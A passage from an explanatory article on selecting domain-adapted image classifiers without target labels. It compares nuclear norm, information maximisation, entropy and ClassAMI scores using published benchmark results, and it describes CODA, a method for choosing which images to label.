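On DomainNet126, the nuclear norm did worst on the two groups of models trained to raise a joint measure, averaging 0.68 for them and 0.81 for the other eight groups. ClassAMI ranked these models very well, so they were not hard to rank in general. The random settings may be part of the reason. In the BNM runs, the weights on the nuclear norm and on the labelled source data each varied between 0 and 1, so some models were pushed strongly towards a high score with little weight on the labelled data that keeps the classes in place.

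This pattern doesn't appear in the Office tasks, where the nuclear norm's correlations for the BNM and IM models were close to those for most other algorithms. The evidence for a specific weakness therefore comes from only one of the two task groups.

The nuclear norm's success on DomainNet126 also depended little on the target images. Its correlation with target accuracy was 0.83 whether Musgrave and colleagues computed it on target images or on source training images. On the Office tasks, the correlation was slightly higher with source validation images (0.60) than with target images (0.57). The score may mostly have separated well-trained models from those that bad settings had damaged on both domains. The target images did matter on MNIST-M, where the nuclear norm computed on source training images had a correlation of −0.19.

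For models trained with BNM or IM, Musgrave and colleagues recommend using ClassAMI to choose among runs. Outside MNIST-M, the top five runs selected with it were on average 2.5 to 2.7 points less accurate than the top five selected with target labels. But ClassAMI needs both source and target features, and its correlation with accuracy on DomainNet126 was −0.46 when it used target features alone. It also failed on MNIST-M, where the BNM runs selected with it averaged 24.8% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for the model before adaptation.

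### When the source data are gone

Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, compared IM, the nuclear norm and entropy by the accuracy of the model each one selected. Their first test covered 21 shifts and let the training algorithms use labelled source data. Averaged over six algorithms, the selected models were 64.5% accurate with IM, 64.3% with the nuclear norm and 62.1% with entropy. Selecting by source accuracy did better, at 65.6%, and selecting with target labels gave 69.9%.

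In this test, the nuclear norm did no worse on models trained with BNM than on the others. The models it selected were 66.9% accurate, 4.2 points below the best available, while the average gap for the other five algorithms was 5.8 points. But a decent model was also easiest to select with BNM. Almost half of its saved models beat the unadapted one, so even a poor score had a good chance of selecting a decent model.

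The results were much worse without source data. Ericsson and colleagues tested three algorithms that adapt to a whole target dataset, then two that adapt separately to each batch of test images. SHOT, which appears in both tests, trains with IM and the model's own predicted labels. TENT minimises entropy. The unadapted model was always among the candidates, so a score could choose to leave the model alone. The table gives the accuracy of the selected models:

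| Target data and algorithm | Entropy | IM | Nuclear norm | Chosen with labels | Unadapted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Whole dataset* | | | | | |
| Office-Home, AAD (clustering) | 4.8% | 59.4% | 62.5% | 65.7% | 56.5% |
| Office-Home, NRC (clustering) | 40.7% | 57.7% | 58.2% | 64.9% | 56.5% |
| Office-Home, SHOT | 59.5% | 54.5% | 54.1% | 64.0% | 56.5% |
| *Batch by batch* | | | | | |
| CIFAR-10-C, TENT | 83.2% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 84.8% | 70.6% |
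| CIFAR-10-C, SHOT | 39.1% | 46.8% | 45.2% | 86.2% | 70.6% |
| Office-Home, TENT | 2.4% | 45.8% | 46.0% | 57.2% | 57.0% |
| Office-Home, SHOT | 7.5% | 10.8% | 9.1% | 60.2% | 57.0% |

Measuring diversity as well as confidence clearly helps when training does not directly raise diversity. For AAD, selecting by entropy gave models with 4.8% accuracy on a dataset with 65 classes, while selecting by IM or the nuclear norm gave models that beat the unadapted one. For TENT on Office-Home, selecting by entropy gave models barely better than guessing, as one would expect if minimising entropy had put most images in a few classes. Selecting by the joint measures avoided the worst of these models, but the ones selected were still 11 points less accurate than the unadapted model.

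With SHOT, the joint measures always selected models worse than the unadapted one. The most serious failure was on Office-Home's batches, where the measures selected models with about 10% accuracy over one with 57%. These results are strong evidence against trusting IM or the nuclear norm after training has raised IM.

IM may not be the only cause of the failure, because SHOT's use of predicted labels may have contributed. Entropy also failed in both batch tests with SHOT, and none of the 12 scores that Ericsson and colleagues tried on Office-Home's batches selected models with accuracy above 36%. But when SHOT adapted to the whole dataset, adding diversity made the selection worse, as entropy alone selected models 5 points more accurate than those selected by either joint measure.

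Small batches are another problem for diversity. If a batch has 64 images drawn at random from 65 equally common classes, only about 41 classes will appear in it. But IM and the nuclear norm are highest when the model gives all 64 images different labels, which limits accuracy to about 64%. Although this can't explain an accuracy of 10% by itself, a model must make errors to get the highest score even when the full dataset is balanced.

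In the batch tests, the algorithms made up to 20 updates on the same images used to compute the scores. Ericsson and colleagues found that using other target images for scoring helped their best scores when source data were available, but it did not help entropy, IM or the nuclear norm, which did best on the images used for adaptation. A model that has learned to sort scans by scanner will sort new scans the same way, so scoring it on new images doesn't expose the error.

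### Using a few labels

Even one label can expose a swap. In the swapped version of Matrix A, the true class of any image shows that the model's confident prediction is wrong. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, present a method called CODA that chooses which images are worth labelling when several models are available:

1. Add up all the models' probabilities for each image to get a provisional label.
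2. Compare each model with these labels to estimate how often it confuses each pair of classes.
3. Ask an expert to label the image expected to reveal most about which model is best.
4. Update the estimates and repeat.

Across 26 model-selection tasks, CODA found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. Collecting those labels takes little effort compared with the harm of deploying one of the failed SHOT models. The provisional labels could skew CODA's early estimates if most candidates are adapted versions of the same network and share its errors, so the expert's first few labels would matter most in that case.
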